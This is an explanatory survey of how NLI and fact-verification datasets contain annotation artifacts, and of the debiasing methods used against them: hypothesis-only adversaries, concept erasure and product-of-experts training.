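# Debiasing natural language understanding models: training objectives and data filtering against spurious correlations

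## Spurious cues in language understanding datasets

Natural language understanding is the part of language technology concerned with what a text means. Researchers usually treat it as a classification task, in which a model reads a sentence or a pair of sentences and picks one label from a short list. The model learns from a large collection of labelled examples, where a word can be correlated with a label even though it has no part in the task. For example, sentences containing "not" may be labelled "contradiction" far more often than other sentences. Researchers call this a spurious correlation, a dataset bias, a shortcut or a cue. "Bias" here means a misleading pattern in data, not prejudice against people, and researchers disagree about which correlations count as "spurious". A model that relies on a cue does well on test data with the same correlation and badly on other data. Debiasing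 methods try to train models that do not rely on such cues.

### Two tasks and their datasets

Most of this research focuses on two tasks, natural language inference (NLI) and fact verification. In NLI, a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction. Fact verification has the same structure, with a claim in place of the hypothesis and retrieved evidence in place of the premise. For example, a sentence describing Kauai as the oldest Hawaiian island refutes the claim that Kauai is the largest island of Fiji.

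Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, used the dog sentences as the example in their instructions to crowd workers. About 2,500 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk read photo captions, without seeing the photos, and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. The resulting Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has 570,152 sentence pairs, about a hundred times as many as any comparable collection. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the procedure with premises from ten genres, including fiction, telephone calls and government documents. Their corpus, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs. Its training set covers only five of the genres, so the corpus has a "matched"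 test set from those five and a "mismatched" one from the rest.

The main dataset for fact verification is FEVER, which Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built from Wikipedia. Annotators wrote short claims based on Wikipedia sentences, then produced altered versions, for example by negating a claim or swapping one entity for another. In a second round, annotators labelled the 185,445 claims as supported, refuted or not enough information. In trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim without adding "not", so Thorne and colleagues changed the interface to flag such negations, but the pattern still appeared in the data.

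### Fine-tuning and cross-entropy loss

From 2018, the usual way to train a model on such data was to fine-tune a pretrained one, and the best known was Google's BERT. In pretraining, which needs no labels, the network receives text from books and Wikipedia with some words hidden and adjusts its parameters (110 million in the smaller version) to predict those words. Fine-tuning then continues to adjust the parameters on the labelled task. *BERT* (2018) joins the two sentences into one sequence, with a marker between them and another in front. The network turns the front marker into a vector C that represents the whole pair. A small new layer W, the only part not pretrained, converts C into one score per label, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

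Cross-entropy loss is the penalty on those probabilities. For an example with correct label y, it equals −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model gave to that label. The loss is about 1.10 if the model divides its probability evenly over three labels, about 0.11 if it gives the correct label 0.9, and zero if it gives the correct label 1. Training takes a small batch of examples at a time (32 for BERT), adjusts all the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes through the whole dataset about three times. The loss depends only on the probability, not on how the model arrived at it. If the word "nobody" is enough for the model to give the correct label, contradiction, a probability of 0.9, the loss falls as far as it would have after a careful comparison of the two sentences, and further training on that example has little left to correct.

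### Guessing the label without the premise

In 2018, two groups independently ran the same check by training a classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. If the label depended on how the premise and hypothesis relate, such a classifier should do little better than always guessing the most common label, which is right about a third of the time.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, and 53.9% and 52.3% of the two MultiNLI test sets. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) used a recurrent neural network and reached 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI. Across these and eight other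 datasets, their classifier beat the majority label on six of the ten. Not all of this success points to faulty data, because one of the six datasets asks about the participants in an event, and there the classifier could use knowledge of the world to guess that experts are sentient and a campaign is not.

Gururangan and colleagues gave the name "annotation artifacts" to the patterns that a collection procedure leaves in a dataset. Most of those in SNLI look like the habits of people writing quickly. A worker who needs a false caption can write that the people in the photo are sleeping or that nobody is there. Poliak and colleagues found that 88% of the SNLI hypotheses containing "sleeping" were contradictions, as were all 52 containing "Nobody". For true captions, workers replaced specific words with vaguer ones, such as "animal" for "dog" or "instrument" for "guitar". For neutral captions,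 they added a reason or a purpose. Gururangan and colleagues suspected that the instructions had primed the workers, since the instructions' dog example contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause about catching a stick. Neutral hypotheses also tended to be the longest, so length is another cue to the label.

No single word accounts for much of this effect, because even the most predictive words are infrequent. There are many cues, and they often span several words. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, searched SNLI for phrases with gaps in them and found, for example, that pairs containing "A", any two words, then "outdoors" and a full stop were labelled entailment 95.9% of the time. MultiNLI is less affected by such cues, though Williams and colleagues had already noticed that 48% of its pairs with negation were contradictions.

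FEVER shows the same fault. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, fine-tuned BERT on the claims without any evidence and got 61.7% accuracy, where guessing gives 33.3%. To find the phrases responsible, they ranked each phrase w and label l by local mutual information:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

The logarithm measures how much the phrase raises the chance of the label, and the factor in front keeps rare phrases from dominating the top of the list. The top phrase for "refuted" was "did not". Of the claims containing it, 83% had that label in the training data and 90% in the development data. World knowledge seems to have contributed little, since the accuracy of another type of claim-only classifier fell only from 57.3% to 54.1% when random word vectors replaced pretrained ones. Evidence still improves accuracy, however. With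 RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reported 61.5% from the claim alone and 88.9% from the claim and evidence together.

### Lexical overlap and HANS

The second recurring cue is word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis, which a hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect. Workers often wrote entailed hypotheses by trimming or rearranging the premise, so shared words suggest entailment. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) describe three nested heuristics that a model might learn from this cue. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made of its words. Under the subsequence heuristic, it entails any unbroken stretch of its text, and under the constituent heuristic, it entails any complete phrase in its grammatical structure.

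The MultiNLI training set contains little evidence against any of these heuristics. It has 2,158 examples that fit the overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could account for them with the negation cue. Complete overlap occurs in well under 1% of the 392,702 training pairs.

McCoy and colleagues wrote a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test whether models had learned these heuristics. It has thirty sentence templates, ten for each heuristic, of which five support the heuristic and five contradict it. Each template generates 1,000 examples from a vocabulary chosen to make every sentence plausible, so models can't infer the label from common sense about who does what to whom. For example, "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer", but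 "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors".

BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI scored 84% on the MultiNLI test set. On HANS, it scored between 95% and 99% on examples where the heuristics give the right answer. Where they give the wrong answer, it scored 16% for overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents, compared with 50% for random guessing. It misclassified every example in which swapping the subject and object changes the meaning. Three older models did about as badly or worse. HANS scores vary a good deal between training runs of the same model.

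People also find HANS harder than MultiNLI, but their errors follow a different pattern. Crowd workers scored 76% and linguists 97%, and the crowd workers' errors were split almost evenly between entailed and non-entailed pairs. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-style examples to the training data, BERT's score on HANS rose to 100% and its MultiNLI accuracy did not change. Its earlier errors therefore came mostly from the training data rather than from an inability to do the task. However, when they left entailed passive sentences out of the added examples but kept the non-entailed ones, BERT got every entailed passive wrong. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, that passives mean non-entailment.

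### Why a high score can hide the problem

Ordinary test sets could not have revealed any of this, because their examples came from the same workers following the same instructions as the training examples, so a cue that holds in one holds in the other. Most in-distribution examples that carry a cue are biased examples, where the cue points to the right label. A model's reliance on the cue shows up on anti-biased examples, where the cue points to a wrong label. In one SNLI example found by Liu and colleagues, the premise describes a bare-chested man with his head in a toilet seat ring, and the hypothesis mentions a gentleman "with no chest hair". The correct label is entailment, but the word "no" suggests contradiction.

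A challenge set collects or creates cases in which the cue is useless or misleading. HANS generates them from templates, while FEVER-Symmetric, from Schuster and colleagues, creates them by crossing claim-evidence pairs. For example, if the original evidence supports the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor, the researchers write a second pair in which he is American in both the claim and the evidence. Each claim contradicts the other pair's evidence, so swapping the evidence adds two refuted pairs to the two supported ones. Every sentence therefore occurs once under each label, the probability of either label given any phrase is exactly 0.5, and a model that reads only the claim can do no better than guess. The researchers made 956 pairs this way from 239 originals.

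The "hard" subsets take less work to build because they reuse existing test data. Gururangan and colleagues kept the test examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. Liu and colleagues kept those in which every cue phrase was associated with a wrong label, 327 of them in the SNLI test set.

| BERT's accuracy (%) | Ordinary test data | Challenge set | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
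| HANS, non-entailed pairs (McCoy and colleagues) | 84 | 4 to 16 | 50 |
| FEVER-Symmetric, newly written pairs (Schuster and colleagues) | 86.2 | 58.3 | 50 |
| Hard subset of SNLI (Liu and colleagues) | 90.5 | 71.2 | 33 |
| Hard subset of MultiNLI (Liu and colleagues) | 83.4 | 75.0 | 33 |

The drop in accuracy varies widely and is smallest on the hard subsets. BERT's 71% accuracy there shows that it uses the premise as well as the cue, and some of those examples may be difficult for reasons unrelated to cues. The drop is largest on HANS, partly because HANS consists entirely of sentences of a kind that is rare in MultiNLI.

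### Why networks learn the easy cue first

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) offers some theoretical reasons why networks learn shortcuts so readily. It analyses linear networks with the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes the output on another. The kernel splits what the network has to learn into separate directions, each with an eigenvalue λ. In the idealised case, the error along a direction after time t is e^(−ηλt) times its starting value, where η is the learning rate. With four times the eigenvalue, the error therefore shrinks to the same fraction of its starting value in a quarter of the time. Lim and colleagues proved that when most training examples form clusters around a shortcut, the shortcut gets the larger eigenvalue. It also keeps more weight in the trained network, provided that the examples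 within a cluster vary.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, likewise found that networks first learn the features that explain the most variance. On images of coloured digits, where colour mostly matched the label, their network learned colour almost at once and the shape of the digit only later. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a task where the true signal lies in a combination of two inputs and a simpler feature correlates with the label. The simple feature competes with the signal and eventually suppresses it.

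The theories disagree on some points. Li and colleagues conclude that training on small batches favours the true feature over the shortcut, yet small batches are the norm in fine-tuning and did not prevent BERT from failing on HANS. All of this work studies simplified networks, images or artificial data. The analogy with negation words is clear, since detecting one word is simpler than comparing two sentences, but it fits lexical overlap less well, because complete overlap is rare in MultiNLI. BERT is now dated, but Li and colleagues write that large language models still exploit dataset-specific shortcuts despite their scale.

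### Where the two remedies act

Filtering deletes the training examples that seem to carry a cue, and the model then trains on the rest with ordinary cross-entropy loss. The other remedy keeps every example and changes the training objective so that using the cue to get an example right does little to reduce the loss of the main model, the one being trained for use. Many versions use a bias-only model, a weak classifier that sees only the cue (for example, the hypothesis without the premise). Its predictions guide the main model's training, and it is not used afterwards.

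Schuster and colleagues made an early attempt to debias models on FEVER by changing the training objective. They gave extra weight in the loss to claims in which a giveaway phrase appears with an unexpected label. BERT's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 61.6% on the newly written symmetric pairs but fell from 86.2% to 84.6% on the ordinary development data. Gururangan and colleagues had early doubts about filtering. They pointed out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed examples, where it would become a new cue. They thought it better to balance the cues across the labels.

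## Adversarial training that removes a known cue from the sentence representation

Adversarial training changes the training objective to stop the network from encoding a known cue. The researcher has to know where the cue lies, and SNLI's hypothesis-only cues are convenient because they lie entirely in the hypothesis. In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) trained a model this way and then examined what its sentence representations still contained. Their companion paper, *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019), derived the method from probability theory and tested it on twelve other test sets.

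### The encoder, the classifier and the adversary

Both papers start from InferSent, a pre-BERT network in which one encoder turns the premise into a vector p and another turns the hypothesis into a vector h. The NLI classifier takes both vectors, their difference and their element-by-element product, and outputs a probability for each label. Belinkov and colleagues added a second classifier, the adversary, which receives only h and learns to predict the same label from the hypothesis-only cues.

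A gradient reversal layer between h and the adversary lets the adversary's errors train the encoder in the opposite direction. Ganin and Lempitsky introduced the layer in 2015 to adapt models to new kinds of data. It leaves h unchanged in the forward pass, when the network computes its predictions. In the backward pass, when training works out how each parameter should change to lower the loss, the layer multiplies the gradient by a negative number. Training therefore updates the adversary's weights to predict the label better and the hypothesis encoder's weights to make that prediction worse. If a higher value in one component of h would help the adversary, the encoder learns to lower it.

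The combined loss is

L = L_NLI + λ_Loss · L_Adv

where both terms are cross-entropy losses, the first for the NLI classifier and the second for the adversary. A further weight, λ_Enc, scales the reversed signal. The hypothesis encoder in effect minimizes

L_NLI − λ_Loss · λ_Enc · L_Adv

If either weight is zero, the encoder trains as usual. Larger weights make it hide the label more thoroughly but increase the risk of hurting performance on the NLI task. Belinkov and colleagues tried six values from 0.05 to 1 for each weight.

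### Where the subtraction comes from

An ordinary classifier models p(y | P, H), the probability of the label y given the premise P and the hypothesis H. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Belinkov and colleagues proposed maximizing p(P | H, y) instead, the probability of the premise given the hypothesis and the label. No model can do well on that by ignoring the premise. By Bayes' rule,

log p(P | H, y) = log p(y | P, H) + log p(P | H) − log p(y | H)

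The probability of a whole sentence is hard to estimate, so the method treats the middle term as a constant. This is a rough assumption for SNLI, where workers wrote each hypothesis about a specific caption. The remaining objective is the usual one minus the log-probability of a hypothesis-only prediction, which the adversary estimates. The subtraction adds 1.10 to the objective when the hypothesis carries no information about the label, since p(y | H) is then 1/3, and adds 0 when a word like "nobody" makes contradiction certain.

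They tested the idea on an artificial task in which the premise entails the hypothesis if both begin with the same letter. In the training data, every entailed hypothesis also ended in the letter c. With ordinary training, the model relied only on the c and scored 50% when it was removed. With the adversary, the model scored 100%, but only at high weights. Training failed whenever the encoder's weight was 1 or below, the whole range they first tried on SNLI.

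### Random premises

Their second technique needs no extra classifier. For a fraction λ_Rand of the training pairs, it replaces the premise with one from another example and keeps the old label. The new premise is usually irrelevant, so a correct prediction on such a pair probably comes from the hypothesis, and the training penalizes it:

L = (1 − λ_Rand) · L_NLI + λ_Rand · L_RandAdv

L_RandAdv is the cross-entropy loss on the altered pairs. Training reverses the gradient of this loss before it reaches the hypothesis encoder and passes none of it to the premise encoder. However, a neutral pair often stays neutral with a random premise, so its old label is still correct and the method penalizes a correct answer.

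The derivation is also weaker here. Since p(y | H) is the average of p(y | P′, H) over possible premises P′, random premises can estimate it, but the loss averages the logarithms of these probabilities, while the formula needs the logarithm of their average. By Jensen's inequality, the result is an upper bound on the objective, not a lower bound as the paper claims, so raising it doesn't guarantee that the objective rises.

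### Gains on other datasets and losses on SNLI

Belinkov and colleagues found that the adversarial classifier lowered accuracy on SNLI's ordinary test set slightly, from 84.2% to 83.6%, while random premises lowered it to 78.3%. Accuracy also fell on the hard subset, the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, although a model free of the cue should do better there. It dropped from 68.0% to 66.3% with the adversary and to 55.6% with random premises. This may be because the hard subset still contains cues, or because the encoder lost information about the hypothesis that the task needs.

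The evidence for the method comes from transfer to other datasets. Belinkov and colleagues trained models on SNLI and tested them on 12 datasets with different cues or none. The adversary improved accuracy on nine of them, by less than 2 points on eight and by 6.5 points on the ninth. Some of the small gains may come from model selection, because for each target dataset the researchers picked the trained model that did best on that dataset's own development data. The selected models lost an average of 1.1 points on SNLI. Training with random premises helped on only 5 of the 12 datasets, but some gains were large, including 31 points on the SICK dataset. With this method, SNLI accuracy fell by an average of 11 points, and the model that gained 17 points on one target lost almost 50 on SNLI.

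With higher weights, from 1.5 to 5, the adversary's gain on SICK rose from 1.8 points to 11, while its drop on the hard subset of SNLI grew from 1.8 points to 4.2. Gains were smallest on MultiNLI, which shares some of SNLI's cues.

Liu and colleagues also trained InferSent with an adversary and tested it on their own hard subset, where every cue phrase points to a wrong label. Accuracy on that subset rose from 58.9% to 59.9%, but overall accuracy on SNLI fell from 84.5% to 81.6%. They suspected that the adversary disturbs the encoding of hypotheses that contain no cue. When they gave examples with known cue phrases more weight in the adversary's loss, and the others more weight in the classifier's, accuracy on the hard subset rose to 63.3%. Example weighting alone gave 61.7% on the hard subset and 84.1% overall, so much of the improvement did not need an adversary.

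### A new classifier recovers the cue

The adversary's accuracy drops during training, but the cue can remain in the representation. Belinkov and colleagues froze the trained hypothesis encoder and trained a new classifier on its output, which did almost as well as a hypothesis-only model trained from scratch. Even with a randomly initialized encoder, a classifier reached 63.3% accuracy, against 34.3% for always predicting the most common label, because the pretrained word vectors that feed the encoder already carry much of the cue. Neither training method updated those vectors.

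Random premises removed more of the cue than the adversarial classifier did. At high weights, a new classifier did worse on the frozen encoder than on a random one, but NLI accuracy fell too. At one setting, random premises also cut the share of contradiction predictions by 43% to 88% for ten words associated with that label, such as "sleeping". With the adversarial classifier, the share rose for some words and fell for others.

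The same failure had already appeared in work on demographic attributes. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to predict the author's race, using dialect as a proxy. They balanced the data so that guessing would give 50% accuracy on both tasks. Without an adversary, a classifier trained afterwards on the encoder's output identified race 64.5% of the time. With adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, but a new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the same tweets, reached 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%. Adversarial training also reduced sentiment accuracy from 67.4% to 64.7%.

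Elazar and Goldberg ruled out overfitting, in which the encoder cleans only the examples it trained on, by training new classifiers on 90% of the original training tweets and testing them on the other 10%, where they still beat chance. The information more likely survives because the adversary has to learn from a representation that keeps changing. The encoder can lower the adversary's accuracy by moving the information somewhere the adversary's current weights do not pick up, so it is still there when training stops. A classifier trained on the frozen encoder can learn from a fixed representation for as long as it needs.

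Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, higher weights and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced recovery of race to 54.8%, the best result on that task, but with ten adversaries, or with a weight of 5, the network could not learn sentiment at all. No setting worked best across their tasks, and they advised against relying on the adversary's own score to measure how much of the cue remains in the representation.

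### Several adversaries at once

Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, returned to NLI with up to 20 adversaries. Their objective for the encoder and the NLI classifier is

(1 − λ) · L_NLI − (λ/n) · (L_1 + … + L_n)

where L_1 to L_n are the losses of the n adversaries, which themselves train to lower them. Elazar and Goldberg had added up their adversaries' losses, so each extra one increased the total pressure on the encoder. Dividing by n keeps the pressure constant, which may be why 20 adversaries trained stably here.

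The test was also stricter. After training, Stacey and colleagues froze the encoder, trained 20 newly initialized classifiers on the hypothesis vector alone and reported the highest accuracy among them. They repeated this for vectors of four sizes:

| Size of the hypothesis vector | No adversary | 1 adversary | 5 adversaries | 10 adversaries | 20 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 65% | 44% | 42% | 43% | 44% |
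| 512 | 65% | 52% | 45% | 44% | 44% |
| 1,024 | 66% | 58% | 53% | 52% | 52% |
| 2,048 | 66% | 62% | 58% | 57% | 53% |

The cue is harder to remove from larger vectors, which need more adversaries. Five are enough for 256 dimensions and ten for 512 or 1,024, but at 2,048 the accuracy of recovering the cue was still falling with 20. Over ten repeated runs, the advantage of five adversaries over one was statistically significant at every size except 256. Belinkov and colleagues had used 2,048 dimensions with a single adversary, which helps to explain why they recovered so much of the cue. Even the lowest recovery accuracies are well above the 34% from guessing the most common label. Raising λ did not work as well as adding adversaries. With one adversary, it removed more of the cue only from λ = 0.9 upwards, where NLI accuracy collapsed, whereas with 20 adversaries NLI accuracy did not fall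 even at the highest values.

All of these results come from linear adversaries and linear classifiers. After training against linear adversaries, new non-linear classifiers recovered 66% at both 512 and 2,048 dimensions, which is no improvement on using no adversary. Non-linear adversaries lowered this to 60% and 62%. Stacey and colleagues argue that if a given type of classifier cannot relearn the cue, a model with that type of classifier on top cannot use it. The argument is sound, but it does not apply to a model with a stronger classifier.

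The ensemble transferred better than a single adversary. On the hard subset of SNLI, the ensemble gained a significant 1.6 points over ordinary training, while a single adversary gained 1.1, which was not significant. Across SNLI and 12 other test sets, the average gain was 2.5 points for the ensemble and 1.6 for one adversary, and accuracy on SNLI itself rose slightly. Most of the ensemble's average gain came from two datasets, where it gained 12.2 and 13.5 points. Its average gain on the other eleven was 0.6.

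### What the method cannot do

The hypothesis-only adversary needs a vector that represents only the hypothesis. BERT does not produce one, because it processes the premise and hypothesis as a single sequence and mixes them from the first layer. Liu and colleagues therefore tested only models with separate sentence vectors and left other models to future work. Attaching the adversary to BERT's joint vector would not help, because training would then remove label information from the same vector that the NLI classifier uses to predict the label.

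An adversary that sees only one sentence's representation also cannot remove lexical overlap, the cue behind the failures on HANS, because neither sentence contains it alone. An adversary could try to predict the amount of overlap instead of the label, but removing that information might also hurt the model, since deciding whether one sentence entails the other involves comparing their words.

Removing a cue can also remove meaning the classifier needs, even when the cue is confined to the hypothesis. In SNLI, "Nobody" nearly always appears with the contradiction label, so an encoder that gives the adversary no useful information has to hide the word. The NLI classifier then cannot tell "Nobody is outside" from "Somebody is outside", whatever the premise. The objective encourages this loss whenever a word is both a cue and part of the meaning, as negation words are.

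### Removing a concept from text representations since 2025

Gradient reversal is still in use. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) applies it to a model that scores job applicants, with a second output that predicts gender through a reversal layer. Much other research has moved to linear guardedness, a goal that it can reach exactly. A representation is linearly guarded when no linear classifier can predict the concept from it. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) traces this shift to the failure that Elazar and Goldberg reported.

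A representation x is linearly guarded against a concept z exactly when their covariance is zero. A formula gives a matrix P that makes the covariance zero, so no adversary is necessary. The standard method, LEACE (2023), picks the P that changes x least. It rescales the representation so that its components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, deletes the directions that correlate with z, and undoes the rescaling. SPLICE, by Holstege and colleagues, also keeps the covariance between x and the task label y the same, so that removing gender from the representation of a biography, for example, does less damage to predicting the profession. Holstege and colleagues also proved that this condition makes no difference if one then trains a new linear classifier without regularization, because all projections that delete the same directions then lead to the same predictions.

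SPLICE cannot help with hypothesis-only cues because the concept to erase from the hypothesis vector is the NLI label itself. The method would have to both remove and preserve the vector's covariance with that label. LEACE avoids this conflict but leaves non-linear traces. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a probe identified race from representations of tweets 88.0% of the time before LEACE and 84.5% after it, where chance is 50%. Two non-linear methods, FaRM and KRaM, reduced this to about 54% but lowered main-task performance by about 2 points.

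Stronger probes recover more of the removed attribute. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested earlier methods, including adversarial fine-tuning, on fine-tuned BERT and reported the highest accuracy among several non-linear probes. After the best earlier method, race or gender could still be predicted with accuracy 12 to 14 points above chance. The paper's own method minimizes a kernel-based measure of dependence that is zero only when the representation and the attribute are independent, and it reduces probe accuracy to chance. Main-task performance dropped less for representations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model than for those from BERT. The drop grew as the attribute became more strongly correlated with the task label in the data, which is the case for a spurious cue.

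*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives how much information can survive perfect erasure and gives a function that reaches this limit, but using it requires knowing the distribution of the representations, which is hard to estimate from little data. Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, still calls general non-linear erasure an open challenge. MUtE predicts which class of the concept a text belongs to and then maps each class onto the same distribution, so that the classes overlap. On BERT representations of short biographies, it reduced gender prediction to chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 80.0% to 70.2%, compared with 55.4% after FaRM and 51.2% after KRaM.

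## Product of experts: training the main model alongside a bias-only model

Product-of-experts training changes how much the main model learns from each example, whereas an adversary removes the cue from the sentence representation, and often some of the meaning with it. The researcher first trains a bias-only model, then trains the main model on the product of the two models' probabilities, so relying on the cue does little to lower the main model's loss. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) and *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) proposed the method at about the same time. The name comes from Geoffrey Hinton's 2002 work on combining simple models by multiplying their probabilities.

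He et al. argued that the problem is the link between a word such as "not" and the label, rather than the word itself. This link can differ between training and test data. Unlike the hypothesis-only adversary, the method works with BERT and can target lexical overlap.

### The two stages

The first stage is to train the bias-only model on features that correlate with the label but cannot solve the task. This requires knowing what the spurious cue is, or at least roughly where it lies. He et al. tried three such models: BERT fine-tuned on the hypothesis alone, a classifier that sums the word vectors of each sentence and so ignores word order, and a classifier with handmade features for word overlap, negation and length. To target the word-overlap cue that HANS tests, Clark et al. used a linear classifier with five features, including whether every hypothesis word appears in the premise, what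 share of them do, and how close the two sentences' word vectors are.

In the second stage, the bias-only model stays fixed. For each training example it gives probabilities b over the labels, the main model gives probabilities p, and the training combines them:

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

Product of experts multiplies the main model's and the bias-only model's probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to 1. Training applies the cross-entropy loss to this combined distribution, p̂, but updates only the main model, which predicts alone at test time.

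He and colleagues call their version DRiFt, for "debias by residual fitting". It adds the two models' raw scores before the softmax, which is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities and renormalizing. The main model fits the residual, which is whatever the bias-only model leaves unexplained.

### What happens to the gradient

Let z_k be the main model's score for label k. The combined probability p̂_k is then proportional to b_k · e^(z_k), and the loss for an example with correct label y is

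−log p̂_y = −z_y − log b_y + log Σ_k b_k e^(z_k)

Differentiating with respect to z_k gives

∂L/∂z_k = p̂_k − 1 for the correct label, and p̂_k for every other label

Ordinary training uses the same formula with p in place of p̂. The method therefore changes only the error signal, which is computed from the true label and the combined prediction instead of the main model's own prediction.

Suppose the main model starts training by giving each of three labels probability 1/3, while the bias-only model detects a cue for entailment and gives b = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Because p is uniform, p̂ equals b. The table gives the push on each score, which is the negative gradient.

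| Correct label and training method | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (cue right), ordinary | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Entailment (cue right), product | +0.20 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Neutral (cue wrong), ordinary | −0.33 | +0.67 | −0.33 |
| Neutral (cue wrong), product | −0.80 | +0.90 | −0.10 |

When the cue points to the correct label, the gradient that raises that label's score falls from 0.67 to 0.20. When the cue points to a wrong label, the gradient that raises the correct label's score grows from 0.67 to 0.90, and the gradient that lowers the score of the cue's label grows from 0.33 to 0.80.

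These pushes cancel out on average. If the cue is right 80% of the time, as the bias-only model's probability implies, the average push on entailment is 0.8 × 0.20 − 0.2 × 0.80 = 0. Under ordinary training it is 0.8 × 0.67 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 0.47, so the main model quickly learns to answer "entailment" whenever the cue appears. With the product, the main model learns nothing from the cue alone, provided that the bias-only model's probabilities are accurate.

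He et al. showed that if the bias-only model is certain and right, the gradient is zero, so the example has no effect on training. If the bias-only model gives every label the same probability, the gradient is the same as in ordinary training.

### The derivation from Bayes' rule

Clark and colleagues justify the product by splitting each example into the cue and the rest. For a label c, Bayes' rule gives

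p(c | cue, rest) ∝ p(c | rest) · p(cue | c, rest)

If the cue and the rest are independent once the label is known, the last factor does not depend on the rest:

p(c | cue, rest) ∝ p(c | rest) · p(cue | c)

Applying Bayes' rule again to p(cue | c) gives

p(c | cue, rest) ∝ p(c | rest) · p(c | cue) / p(c)

Ordinary training estimates the left side, and p(c | rest) is the prediction a debiased model should make. That model can't be trained directly, because there is usually no way to remove the cue from an example. A sentence pair stripped of its word overlap, for instance, becomes a different pair. The bias-only model can estimate p(c | cue), however, so if the product of both models matches the left side, the main model estimates p(c | rest). Clark and colleagues drop p(c) for MultiNLI because its three labels are equally common.

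Independence given the label means, for example, that among contradictions a hypothesis is equally likely to contain "not" whatever the premise describes. Independence fails when something else in the example shows whether the cue is reliable.

### Three artificial cues

To test the method on a known bias, Clark and colleagues added an artificial token, "0", "1" or "2", to the start of the hypothesis in MultiNLI examples. Each token stands for a label. The bias-only model sees only this token, and the main model is a recurrent network. In the test data the token is random, so a model that relies on it loses accuracy.

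- **Indicator.** The token matches the correct label 80% of the time.
- **Excluder.** The token matches the correct label only 3% of the time, so it usually rules out one label.
- **Dependent.** In 80% of examples the token matches the label with 90% probability, and a "0" at the end of the hypothesis marks these examples. In the other 20% the first token is random and the hypothesis ends in "1". The bias-only model does not see the token at the end.

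| Accuracy with a random token (%) | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.4 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Reweighting | 75.4 | 70.4 | 69.8 |
| Product | 76.3 | 77.3 | 71.9 |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 76.8 | 77.9 | 75.8 |
| Training data with random tokens | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

The reweighting baseline multiplies each example's loss by one minus the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label. It works on Indicator but hardly helps on Excluder, where the bias-only model rules out one label and splits the remaining probability evenly between the others. The correct label therefore gets a probability of about 0.485 in 97% of the examples. Nearly every example then has a weight of about 0.5, which amounts to ordinary training, because there are almost no examples without the cue for reweighting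 to favour.

The product avoids this difficulty because it acts on each label separately. With b = (0.03, 0.485, 0.485) and a uniform p, the push against the excluded label drops from 0.33 to 0.03, so training gives the main model almost no signal to learn the exclusion. The model still receives a push of about 0.5 towards whichever of the other two labels is correct.

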